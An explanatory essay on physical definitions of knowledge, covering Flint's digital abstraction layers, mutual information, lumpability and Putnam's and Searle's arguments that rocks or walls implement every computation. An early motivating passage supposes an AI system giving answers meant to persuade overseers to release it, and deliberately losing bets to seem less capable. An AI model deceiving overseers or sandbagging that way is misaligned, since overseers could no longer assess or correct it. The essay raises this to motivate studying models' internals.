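# Can knowledge be located by finding a computation in a physical system? Triviality arguments and the digital abstraction definition of knowledge

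## Why look for knowledge in the computation a physical system carries out?

One way to say what a physical object knows is to find a computation it carries out and measure how much information the computation's states carry about the world. The measure comes from information theory. The idea that a physical object can carry out a computation comes from the philosophy of computation, where philosophers disagree about what it means. Some have argued that, on the simplest account, even a rock carries out every computation.

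In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) imagines a closed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about. Someone points to one region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what would have to be true of the physics for the claim to be right, and asks the same about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and about a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next. The person testing the claim isn't told how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where the knower stops and its surroundings begin, or what mechanism does the computing.

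Flint wants a definition of knowledge rather than a practical way to detect it. The definition can't treat "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, though it may define them along the way. It should also cover every entity that steers the future towards a goal, since Flint's working hypothesis is that power over an environment requires knowledge of it. The six posts of the series *The accumulation of knowledge* try out four definitions. Only the third, the digital abstraction definition, involves looking for a computation.

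The motive comes from AI, where engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour by hand. A training process searches through an enormous number of possible settings for ones that score well, and the engineers may end up with little idea of how the result works. In Flint's example, a robot vacuum might have acquired a detailed understanding of the people it lives with, and its owner would want to know this whether or not the vacuum ever acted on it. Questioning a system may not reveal what it knows, because a system that had come to understand its own training might give whatever answers would persuade its overseers to release it. Flint adds that offering it bets would be no more reliable, because it might accept losses now to seem less capable than it is. A definition of knowledge that applies to a system's internals would let builders investigate what a model knows separately from what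 it outputs.

### Pattern and material

Looking for a likeness between an object and the world would miss knowledge stored in a computer. A paper chart has the shape of the coastline it depicts, but nobody who inspected a computer's memory chips at a single moment would see a coast in the chart stored there. Looking for physical traces of the world would include too much. Light reflected from the Earth disturbs the atoms of a rock in orbit, so the rock's surface carries a great deal of information about human affairs, but Flint does not count that as knowledge.

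Computation looks promising on both counts. A particular computation is defined by the pattern of its steps, and many materials can go through the same pattern. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the classic argument that the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems cannot be of theoretical importance, because Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century machine was not electrical and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, worked through a run of a small Turing machine (an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with pencil and paper, then typed the same sequence into the file of his article. He counts the marks in the notebook and the symbols on the screen as two physical realisations of one computation. A search for such patterns could in principle find the chart in the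 computer's memory, whatever code the memory uses.

Looking for computation also seems to distinguish a disk from a rock. Flint's *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021) describes how engineers design a computer so that anyone who knows which memory cells are "high" and which are "low" can predict what the machine will do next, without tracking individual electrons. The traces that stray light leaves in a rock do not appear to belong to any such system of states. In the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) says it is undoubtedly intuitive that a laptop computes and a rock does not, but that this intuition is harder to justify than one might expect.

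### Configurations and groupings

A low-level configuration is a complete physical state of a system, such as one exact arrangement of the electrons in a memory cell. A high-level configuration is a set of low-level configurations that someone treats as a single state, such as all the electron arrangements that make the cell "high". Flint's second example is DNA. The atoms in a base can sit in many slightly different positions, but a geneticist sorts all of these arrangements into just four high-level configurations, A, C, G and T.

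A grouping, which mathematicians call a partition, puts each low-level configuration into exactly one group. For example, the six configurations of a die can be grouped into odd and even, or into three or less and more than three. Even small systems have many possible groupings. Four configurations can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975 ways, most of which don't match any concept we have a word for.

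The possible low-level configurations of a system form a space, which physicists call phase space. For a pendulum that swings in one plane, this space has two dimensions, angle and speed, and each point is one complete state of the pendulum. For a rock, it has an enormous number of dimensions, because every particle contributes its own position and momentum. As time passes, the system traces a path through the space. A group of configurations is a region of the space, which doesn't have to be in one piece. It may consist of scattered patches that share no physical property and belong together only because someone grouped them.

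### Automata and implementation

Mathematicians study computation without any physical system in view. The simplest of their models, and the one on which much of the dispute turns, is the finite automaton. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, and a transition table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. Schweizer mentions parking ticket dispensers as devices that people readily describe in this way. Suppose that a ticket costs two coins and that the machine has a refund button. Two states are enough:

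| Current state | Input: coin | Input: refund button |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing paid | One coin paid | Nothing paid |
| One coin paid | Nothing paid (and a ticket comes out) | Nothing paid |

In an automaton with no inputs, each state has one successor. For example, a traffic light on a timer goes from green to amber to red and back to green.

The table is an abstract object. Implementation is the relation between such an object and a physical system that carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* treats what this relation consists in as a separate problem, which the mathematical theory of computation does not address. The entry also distinguishes this problem from the question of what a computer can simulate. A program may model the flow of a river accurately, but that does not mean the river is running a program.

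Most answers start from a mapping, a rule that assigns states of the automaton to physical states of the system. A lever in the down position might stand for "one coin paid" in one ticket dispenser, and a voltage near five volts might do so in another. A physical description of the dispenser distinguishes infinitely many states, but the table has only two, so the mapping assigns states of the automaton to groups of physical states. Physical states that fit neither automaton state, such as a lever stuck halfway, can be left out of the mapping.

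The simple mapping account holds that a suitable mapping is all that implementation takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. For an automaton M without inputs it comes to this. A physical system P implements M if there is a grouping of P's low-level configurations, and a function f from the groups to the states of M, such that:

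- whenever P is in a group g, and M's table leads from the state f(g) to a state s,
- P next enters a group g′ for which f(g′) = s.

For an automaton with inputs, the mapping must also match physical events, such as a coin pressing on a spring, to the inputs in the table.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a rock warmed by the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to the state 0, and T+1 and T+3 to the state 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. An automaton that flips its state at every step can go through the same sequence, so by the simple mapping account the rock has implemented that automaton.

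In the definition, "whenever" covers only the times when the rock is actually in a given group during the period in question, not what the rock would have done on a cloudy day. Logicians call this kind of statement a material conditional, meaning that "if A, then B" counts as false only when A happens and B does not.

### Entropy and mutual information

Finding a computation in an object does not yet tell anyone what the object's states have to do with the world. For that, Flint's definitions use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. If the outcomes of X have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

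H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½, so its entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because a person who always guessed heads would usually be right. A DNA base that is equally likely to be A, C, G or T has an entropy of 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions.

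Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the gap between the uncertainty of the two things taken separately and their uncertainty taken together:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Let X be the result of a fair coin toss and Y be what a clerk writes down about it. If the clerk never makes a mistake, only two combinations can occur, heads with "heads" and tails with "tails", each with probability ½. The pair then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the clerk doesn't look and writes down the result of a second fair coin toss instead, all four combinations are equally likely, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and the mutual information is zero. If the clerk gets one toss in ten wrong, the two correct combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two mistaken ones 0.05 each, so the pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits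 and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

A clerk who always writes the opposite of what the coin shows also scores a full bit. Mutual information does not depend on the code, so it suits Flint's problem, where nobody supplies a code. Suppose the container holds a computer with a camera, and someone sets it up many times, hiding an object in one of eight places with equal probability. Before the computer scans the room, its memory has no mutual information with the object's position. Once it has found the object and recorded the place without error, it has 3 bits, in whatever format it stores them. The repetitions are essential because both quantities depend on probabilities, which a single snapshot of the memory and the room does not supply.

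### Layers and activations

This vocabulary applies to neural networks with little adjustment. A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph, computes a second list from the first, a third from the second, and so on until the last list gives the output. Each list is a layer, and each number in it is the activation of one unit. In a common design, a unit multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs of 2 and 3, a unit with weights 1 and −1 gets a total of −1, so its activation is 0, while a unit with weights 0.5 and 1 has an activation of 4. The network then computes the next layer from the list (0, 4). Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations change with every input.

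For a neural network, the list of activations usually serves as the low-level configuration, although each list already groups together many configurations of the electrons in the chip. Each move from one layer to the next counts as a step in time. A group might contain every list whose second activation is greater than 3. We can then calculate the mutual information between membership of that group and some fact about the input, such as whether the photograph shows a dog.

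## How does the digital abstraction definition of knowledge work, and where does it fail?

Most ways of grouping a system's configurations are no help in predicting it. Flint's third definition of knowledge keeps only the groupings in which the current group settles which group comes next, and he calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. Let T be the rule that takes each low-level configuration to its successor, and let g(x) be the group that contains configuration x. In symbols, g is a layer if, for every pair of configurations x and y,

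g(x) = g(y) implies g(T(x)) = g(T(y)).

If two configurations are in the same group, the configurations that follow them one step later must also share a group. The groups then have their own transition rule and form an automaton without inputs. This condition applies to every configuration, including those the system never enters, so it is stricter than the simple mapping account, which covers only the states a system actually passes through.

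Consider a device with eight low-level configurations, numbered 0 to 7. At each step it moves up by two and wraps around at the end, so T(x) = x + 2 mod 8. It therefore cycles through either 0, 2, 4 and 6 or 1, 3, 5 and 7. Grouping the configurations into odd and even gives a layer, with the rule that odd stays odd and even stays even. Grouping them into a low half (0 to 3) and a high half (4 to 7) does not give a layer, because knowing only that the device is in its low half doesn't determine which half it will be in next. Configurations 0 and 2 are both low, but 0 leads to 2, which is low, while 2 leads to 4, which is high.

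Splitting the two halves further fixes the failure. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for finding the fewest low-level distinctions that matter to a grouping's future, by merging any two histories that lead to the same predictions. The device's present number is enough to make these predictions. The sequence of halves is low, low, high, high from 0 or 1, and low, high, high, low from 2 or 3. The other four numbers also fall into two pairs, so the method gives the groups {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7}. These groups form a layer whose rule is to move to the next pair.

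There are 4,140 ways to group eight configurations, and only 16 of them are layers for this device. Two of the 16 would be layers for any deterministic system. One puts all the configurations in a single group, so there is nothing to predict. The other gives each configuration its own group, so the group identifies the exact configuration, and T gives the next one. Rosas and colleagues arrange the self-contained groupings of a system from fine to coarse, with these two at the ends.

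### Lumpability

Where chance plays a part, a group can at best fix the probabilities of the groups that might follow. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. In a textbook of 1960, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described when such a chain is lumpable. For any two states x and y in the same group, and for every group B, the total probability of moving into B must be the same:

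Σ p(z | x) = Σ p(z | y), with both sums running over the states z in B.

Flint's condition is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

Rosas and colleagues work through a chain with three states, a, b and c, in which a and b share a group. Six numbers describe the chain, but lumpability imposes only one equation, p(c|a) = p(c|b). If a moves to c with probability 0.3, then b must too, but the remaining 0.7 can be divided between a and b in any way.

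The same paper describes a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, drawn at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. When the left chamber holds z molecules, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are in the chamber, so grouping the gas's states by z gives a lumpable grouping. The gas therefore has a layer that nobody designed, so having a layer can't be what separates a computer from other matter.

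The high-level record can also hide a failure. In another of their examples, states 1 and 2 make up group A, and states 3 and 4 make up group B. States 1 and 3 always lead into A, and states 2 and 4 always lead into B, with an equal chance of landing in either member of the group. If the chain is equally likely to start in each of the four states, the sequence of groups looks like the tosses of a fair coin. Yet someone who knows the exact state can predict the next group with certainty.

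Mutual information gives a measure of how badly a grouping fails. Let X be the low-level state, Y its group and Y′ the next group. Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014), in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, use the condition

I(Y′; X | Y) = 0,

a form of the informational closure that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2006. It means that once we know the group, the exact state adds nothing to a prediction of the next group. If all eight numbers of the device are equally likely, the quantity is 0 bits for odd and even. For the low and high halves it is a full bit, because the current half is no guide to the next one and the exact number settles it.

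A grouping can pass this test and still be useless for prediction. Suppose one part of a system is pure noise, generated afresh at every step. Knowing the exact state of the whole system doesn't help predict the next value of the noise, so a grouping that keeps only the noise passes. Rosas and colleagues treat this case as computationally trivial, like the single group. Flint's wording excludes it, since he wants the current group to allow a prediction.

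### Flint's examples

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* gives three examples of layers, which fit the condition to different degrees. A computer's memory cells fit best, because their contents determine the next instruction and therefore the next contents. For DNA, Flint describes the grouping into four bases but gives no rule for how one group follows another. Most of the time a base stays the same, which makes the sequence a layer in the same way that odd and even are a layer. He also leaves out any arrangement of atoms that isn't one of the four molecules. A grouping with such gaps needs an extra condition, that configurations inside the groups never lead to one outside them.

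His third example is a version of the Game of Life that runs inside the Game of Life. In the ordinary game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Enthusiasts have built a pattern in which each block of many thousands of cells acts as one large cell, switching on and off by the same rules. Machinery between the blocks carries signals from each block to its neighbours. Flint groups the low-level states by the pattern of large cells they display, so the current pattern of large cells is enough to predict the next.

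One step of the large game takes many steps of the small game, so T has to stand for a whole cycle of the small game. The grouping is also a layer only over states in which the machinery works, a restriction that Flint does not mention. A stray live cell inside a block could jam its machinery while the large pattern looked the same. The damaged and intact states would then share a group but lead to different groups, which the condition forbids.

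Flint contrasts this with a grouping that fails, by whether each row of the grid contains an odd or even number of live cells. A single live cell with no neighbours and three live cells side by side both start with one odd row and all the others even. At the next step, the single cell dies, leaving every row even, while the three cells turn into a column of three, making three rows odd. Knowing which rows are odd therefore isn't enough to determine which will be odd at the next step.

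Whether a ring of cells contains an odd or even number of 1s, its parity, can be a layer without being able to store information. Rosas and colleagues discuss a ring in which each cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Each cell is counted three times, so the parity of the whole ring never changes and stores one bit permanently. In a second automaton, where parity is also a layer, each cell combines only itself and one neighbour. Each cell is then counted twice, so the parity is even after one step whatever it was before, and the bit is lost.

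### How engineers make a layer hold

The voltage in a wire can take any value, so engineers have to create the two groups "high" and "low". *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* describes how they make the voltages in a circuit cluster at two extremes so that they can draw a dividing line in the empty middle. In practice, they leave a gap between the groups instead of a line. In transistor–transistor logic, a widely used family of 5-volt chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as low and an input above 2.0 volts counts as high. Designers make sure that no signal is between these values at the moment when it matters.

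A chip in this family must output less than 0.4 volts for a low signal and more than 2.4 volts for a high one. Each limit is 0.4 volts stricter than the matching limit for inputs, and this difference is the noise margin. If a chip sends 2.4 volts and interference along the wire takes away 0.3, the next chip receives 2.1 volts and still treats the signal as high.

The next chip outputs a clean high or low signal rather than passing the 2.1 volts along. A logic gate is in effect an amplifier whose output changes steeply when the input is in the middle of its range and hardly at all near either end. An inverter, which turns high into low and low into high, outputs a proper high signal whether it receives 0.1 volts or 0.7, so errors shrink at each gate. Without this restoration, a disturbance of 0.1 volts at each of ten gates could add up to a full volt and push a low signal out of its group.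 A clock makes the circuit store new values only after the signals have had time to settle, so T for a computer is one tick of the clock.

A cosmic ray occasionally strikes a chip and flips a bit. Two electron arrangements in the same group can then lead to different groups, depending on details that the layer leaves out. Real computers therefore satisfy Flint's condition only with very rare exceptions, and the condition as he states it allows none. It would be easy to add a tolerance, such as a small maximum value for I(Y′; X | Y), but someone would have to choose that value.

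### Two coins

Flint defines the knowledge in a region as the mutual information between the high-level configurations of a layer in that region and the low-level configurations of the whole system. Knowledge accumulates when this quantity rises. The definition should count what a genome holds about the environments of an organism's ancestors, what computers record and what synapses store, but not the imprints of stray light. The light that enters a computer's camera also strikes the computer's metal case and displaces electrons there, so the exact state of the case may hold as much information about the room as the memory does. Flint hoped that the displaced electrons would belong to no layer.

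We can check this with the eight-state device. Its starting number is written in binary, so 1 is 001 and 6 is 110. Someone outside the device tosses two fair coins. Coin A sets the lowest bit, coin B sets the highest, and a random process inside the device sets the middle one. All eight numbers are then equally likely, and each grouping has the following mutual information, in bits, with the coins and with the whole system (the coins and the device together).

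| Grouping | A layer? | Coin A | Coin B | Both coins | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd and even | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pairs, from {0,1} to {6,7} | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight groups | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Low and high halves | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the table are for the starting moment. As the device runs, the layers keep their information about the coins, provided that the observer knows how many steps have passed, but the low and high halves don't. After one step, the half depends on the middle bit as well as on coin B, and its mutual information with that coin drops to zero. The mutual information returns to one bit after two steps and keeps alternating between these values. Flint's condition is therefore somewhat useful, because information in a layer doesn't appear and disappear with details that the layer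 ignores.

Suppose the designers meant the device to record coin A, with odd and even as its official digital states, and coin B is like the stray light on the computer's case. The odd/even layer has no information about coin B, as Flint wanted. But the eight separate groups are also a layer, and that layer has a full bit of information about coin B. The same problem arises with the computer's case. If every arrangement of its electrons is its own group, then g(x) = g(y) only when x and y are identical, so the condition is satisfied automatically and every displaced electron counts as knowledge again.

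Explicitly excluding the finest grouping would not help much. We could merge 0 with 4 and 2 with 6 and leave the odd numbers separate. These six groups also form a layer, with 1.5 bits about the two coins. A rock would have vastly more of these near-finest layers. The strict condition thus excludes a laptop because of the occasional cosmic ray, yet allows a list of the positions of all the electrons in its case. Flint's examples all involve a few groups that survive disturbance, but his formula doesn't require the groups to be few or to survive disturbance. Putnam's argument about rocks depends on a similar freedom to choose groupings.

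### Information about itself

The last column of the table contains a more basic problem. The whole system includes the region, so anyone who knows the low-level configuration W of the whole system also knows the group. Adding the group to W therefore adds no uncertainty, H(g,W) = H(W), and

I(g;W) = H(g) + H(W) − H(g,W) = H(g).

A layer's mutual information with the whole system is the layer's own entropy. It measures how much the layer varies from run to run, whatever causes the variation, so a hard disk full of random digits would get the highest possible score. The four pairs score two bits, one from coin B and one from the random process inside the device.

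A reader made this point about a layer's information on its own low-level state in the comments under *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, and Flint accepted it. He had thought that layers solved the problem of self-knowledge. If a computer used an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor, he wanted that to count as a gain in knowledge, whereas a rock that is "a perfect map of itself" should gain none. Measuring entropy doesn't capture this distinction. If every run uses the same model of processor, the computer produces the same diagram every time, so the diagram adds no entropy. Filling the same memory with noise would add a great deal.

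The obvious fix is to measure only information about what lies outside the region. In the table, this means using the column for both coins. The random middle bit no longer counts, and the disk full of random digits scores zero. But this also excludes all self-knowledge. We could recover some of it by dividing the computer in two and measuring how much information the memory carries about the processor, across many runs with different processors. The result would then depend on where we divide the computer, and Flint had hoped to assume as little as possible about such boundaries. The fix also doesn't solve the problem with the finest grouping, because the displaced electrons in the case carry information about the room outside.

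### Taking in information

A device that strictly follows Flint's condition could never learn anything. If its next group depends only on its present group, then nothing outside can affect which group comes next. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then implies that the layer's mutual information with any fixed fact about the outside world cannot rise. The eight-state device got its information about the coins because someone set its starting number by them, and it can't gain information about a third coin while it runs.

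Flint's computer with a camera plainly takes in information as it runs, so the condition needs a place for inputs. Let u and v be low-level inputs, such as exact patterns of light on a sensor, and let h be a grouping of inputs. Then g and h together give a layer if

g(x) = g(y) and h(u) = h(v) together imply g(T(x,u)) = g(T(y,v)).

Rosas and colleagues define computational closure as a pair of groupings, one of an automaton's states and one of its inputs, that together produce another deterministic automaton.

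Suppose the eight-state device moves up by 2 + u at each step, where u is a brightness from 0 to 3. Odd and even numbers still form a layer if we group the inputs into odd and even. If we group them into dim (0 and 1) and bright (2 and 3), the layer breaks, because a dim input changes the parity if it is 1 but not if it is 0. Now suppose a third coin, C, sets the input to 0 or 1. If the device was certain to start on an even number, its parity after the step carries one bit about coin C. If coin A had set the starting parity, the new parity shows only whether coins A and C came up the same. The definition would count this one bit about the two coins together as knowledge, even though the parity carries no information about either coin alone.

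Biehl and colleagues give an example in which the input comes from another part of the same system. Their artificial universe has six states and moves between them partly by chance. One grouping, into states 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, serves as a memory. A second grouping, with states 1 and 4 in one group and the rest in the other, serves as a sensor. The sensor's current group determines the memory's next group. States 1 and 2 are in the same memory group but lead to different memory groups, so the memory is not a layer by itself. It becomes one when the sensor's group counts as its input.

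Adding inputs makes the definition more realistic but no more selective. The exact arrangement of electrons in a piece of metal, together with every detail of the light striking it, determines the next arrangement. The finest grouping of states and the finest grouping of inputs therefore always satisfy the extended condition, so the definition again counts the imprints of stray light as knowledge. We must now choose a grouping of inputs as well as a grouping of states.

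### The data recorder

Flint's own reason for giving up the definition would remain even if we could pick out the right layer. A computer that only stores every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that builds a model from the same images and then discards the images. Flint grants that the first computer accumulates some knowledge, but he finds it strange that replacing the raw data with a model should count as a loss. He would worry much less about his robot vacuum storing sensor data than about it holding a model of human psychology derived from that data.

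The data-processing inequality explains why no layer can avoid this result. Let E be the environment, D the stored data and M a model that a program computes from D. Given D, the model has no further connection with E, so I(M;E|D) = 0. The information that D and M together carry about E can be split up in two ways:

I(D,M;E) = I(D;E) + I(M;E|D) = I(D;E)

I(D,M;E) = I(M;E) + I(D;E|M).

Since I(D;E|M) can't be negative, I(M;E) can't be greater than I(D;E). If the computer keeps the data alongside the model, the total mutual information with E doesn't change.

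Suppose a machine watches three tosses of a bent coin that is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. A log of the three tosses carries about 0.86 bits about which kind of coin it is. The number of heads carries the same amount, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter to this question. The machine's best guess, based on the majority, carries about 0.82 bits. Flint describes exchanging data for a model as always a net decrease in information, which is slightly too strong, since the number of heads loses none here. But the guess carries the least information of the three, even though it is what someone about to bet on the coin would want.

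Bertschinger and colleagues proposed non-trivial informational closure as a measure intended to capture how well a system models its surroundings. It is the information that the system's state carries about past inputs minus the new information that enters with the latest input. The idea is that a system with a good model can predict its inputs, so little new information should enter. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) applies the measure to a learner that observes independent random events and counts how often each outcome occurs. These counts are all a statistician would need to estimate the probabilities.

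They found that the learner's score is the entropy of its counts minus the entropy of a single event. For a fair coin, the score is 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two and about 0.81 after three, and it grows without limit. Even a perfect model can't predict a fair coin, so the inflow stays at one bit per toss and the learner never becomes closed. The measure correctly gives a rising score to a system that is learning, but by the same formula a recorder that stored every toss would score 2 bits after three tosses, compared with the learner's 0.81.

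Flint concluded that it's unclear whether digital abstraction layers are fundamentally related to knowledge. Information must be useful and accessible to guide action towards a goal, and he sees layers as one way to think about what that means physically. He thinks the deeper problem is mutual information, which can't distinguish raw observations from a model someone could act on. A reader added that making a valuable abstraction requires discarding some information. Later researchers have tried to measure usable information, which depends on what a limited class of decoders can extract.

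Flint's next definition, discussed in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), did not use information theory. Flint compares a go-kart that plans its turns from camera images with one that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and stores all its sensor data on a hard drive. The recording kart has more mutual information with the track. Flint then imagines freezing the world as each kart enters a right turn and replacing it with a left turn. The planning kart drives worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it has already committed to a right turn. The recording kart drives just as it would have if the turn had always been a left, so by this test it knows less. The new definition fails on a different case, in which a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone has used it.

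## Why would a rock or a wall implement every computation?

On the simple mapping account, a system implements an automaton if its physical states can be grouped in any way, however contrived, that makes its actual changes of state match the automaton's table. Three philosophers used this freedom to argue that ordinary objects implement unexpected computations. Of the three, only Hilary Putnam gave a detailed proof.

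### The pail and the wall

The earliest argument, which Ian Hinckfuss put forward in the 1970s, concerns a bucket of water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Lycan first discussed it in print in 1981. A pail of spring water standing in the sun contains convection currents, breeding bacteria and colliding molecules. With so much activity, the water might by chance go through the steps of a human mental program, if only for a moment. Functionalism holds that what makes something a pain or a belief is its role among inputs, outputs and other internal states, whatever it is made of. A functionalist would therefore seem forced to say that the water briefly had thoughts.

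The argument is weak because it relies on a coincidence. A functionalist could reply that the match is extremely unlikely, or accept that a pail of water in which it occurred would briefly think, without conceding that every pail implements every computation.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 lecture, the philosopher Searle (2002) made the much bolder claim that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. His reason was that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He repeated the argument in a 1992 book.

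Searle neither describes the pattern nor gives a method for finding it. Sprevak (2012) notes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, but a reader could still reasonably insist that Searle prove the pattern exists.

The number of atoms in a wall doesn't prove that the wall implements every computation. Suppose that each of 10²⁵ atoms flips at random between two states, 0 and 1, and that we want an atom whose states match a given run of 100 zeros and ones. The chance that any one atom matches is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so we would expect to search more than 100,000 walls before finding one. A match is much easier to find if we may group the atoms' states as we like. For example, we could group them by parity, which is whether the number of atoms in state 1 is odd or even. With just 110 atoms, there is a better than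 99.9% chance that every possible run of 100 zeros and ones matches the parity of some subset. A run of a billion steps would need only slightly more than a billion atoms, far fewer than a wall contains. Searle's conclusion is therefore more plausible than his argument for it, but only because we are free to choose a grouping after seeing what the atoms did.

### Putnam's theorem

Hilary Putnam's argument uses the same freedom but doesn't rely on chance. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes the central steps.

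Putnam starts from the principle that an ordinary open system is never in the same low-level configuration twice (the principle of noncyclical behaviour). He argues that light and gravity from natural clocks, processes that mark the passage of time, reach every such system. These influences keep changing the exact physical state of even a rock that looks the same all afternoon. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state. He accepts the principle anyway, because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat would still be remarkable.

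Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and divide this period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of configurations the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Each set is a region of the rock's phase space. Since the rock never repeats a configuration, no two regions overlap.

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He joins the regions into two larger groups:

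a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

Philosophers call states like these disjunctive because "or" connects their parts. If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA in seven minutes. Whenever it leaves one of these states, it enters the other, so it satisfies the simple mapping account.

The eight-state device discussed earlier shows why the rock must not repeat a state. If the device starts at 0, it goes through 2, 4 and 6 and then returns to 0. Suppose we want it to match an automaton that cycles through three states, X, Y and Z. Then 0, 2, 4 and 6 would have to stand for X, Y, Z and X, and the second 0 would have to stand for Y. But 0 already stands for X, so the mapping fails.

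According to Chalmers, Putnam uses time only to pick out the configurations that make up a and b, so some critics misread him when they treat these as states that change with time, with a meaning just "an odd-numbered minute". Suppose a walker never crosses her own track, and someone later paints the stretches she covered in odd-numbered minutes red and the other stretches blue. The paint stays where it is, so a place on the track is red or blue at any hour. The ground off the track remains unpainted, just as Putnam's grouping leaves out every configuration the rock did not pass through. Critics use this gap when they ask what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

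### A rock that does long division

The same seven regions will serve for an automaton that does more than alternate. To divide 1 by 54 by hand, we start with a remainder of 1. At each step we multiply the remainder by ten, divide by 54, write down the whole-number part as the next decimal digit, and keep the new remainder. The remainders go from 1 to 10, then to 46, then to 28 and back to 10, after which they repeat. An automaton with these four remainders as its states has the following run:

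| Minute beginning | Region | Alternating automaton | Remainder | Digit written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | 10 | 1 |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | 46 | 8 |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | 28 | 5 |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | 46 | 8 |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | 28 | 5 |

We let s1 stand for the remainder 1, "s2 or s5" for 10, "s3 or s6" for 46, and "s4 or s7" for 28. On the simple mapping account, the rock has computed 1/54 to seven decimal places, 0.0185185, and has also implemented an alternating automaton during the same seven minutes. But nothing about the rock indicates that s2 belongs with s5, so whoever groups the states has to do the division first.

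This method works for any automaton without inputs. Each state has only one successor, so once a state recurs, the automaton repeats the same loop forever. A run of seven states can therefore follow only 22 patterns, ranging from seven different states to the same state seven times, and we can join the seven regions to fit any of them. For a longer run, we can divide the same seven minutes into more intervals, even seven million.

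Putnam did not want the match to be a coincidence, so he also argued that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b. He imagined someone with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in state a at a certain moment and knows what is acting on its boundary. This person could deduce the rock's exact configuration and, if they also knew what would act on the rock afterwards, could work out that it would enter state b. Chalmers rejects this step because the rock's state at one time should determine its next state without information about later influences.

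*Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) gives a more general version that applies to Turing machines and computer programs as well as finite automata. Any physical system has infinitely many microscopic states, so we can sort them into as many groups as a computational model has states. We then pair each group with one state of the model and define one group as leading to another whenever the model's table has the corresponding transition, so the two structures must match. But as it stands, this version defines the transitions between groups without showing that the rock makes them. The simple mapping account requires the rock to go from each group to the right successor, which Putnam guarantees by taking his regions in chronological order.

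### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

Putnam conceded that his theorem does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, such as the ticket dispenser. He thought that our purposes in describing a machine restrict what may serve as an input or an output, so we can't count just any physical event in a rock as a coin or a ticket.

If we dropped this restriction, the problem would return. Sprevak imagines a thin boundary layer around the system. The layer is itself an open system that never repeats a configuration, so we could group its states to stand for any sequence of inputs and outputs. To avoid concluding that the wall runs a word processor, we have to require inputs and outputs of a particular physical kind, such as keystrokes and written text.

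Even with this requirement, Putnam argued for a more limited result, that a system implements every automaton that shares its inputs and outputs. Much as before, we match the system's successive regions to the states the automaton would go through given the same inputs.

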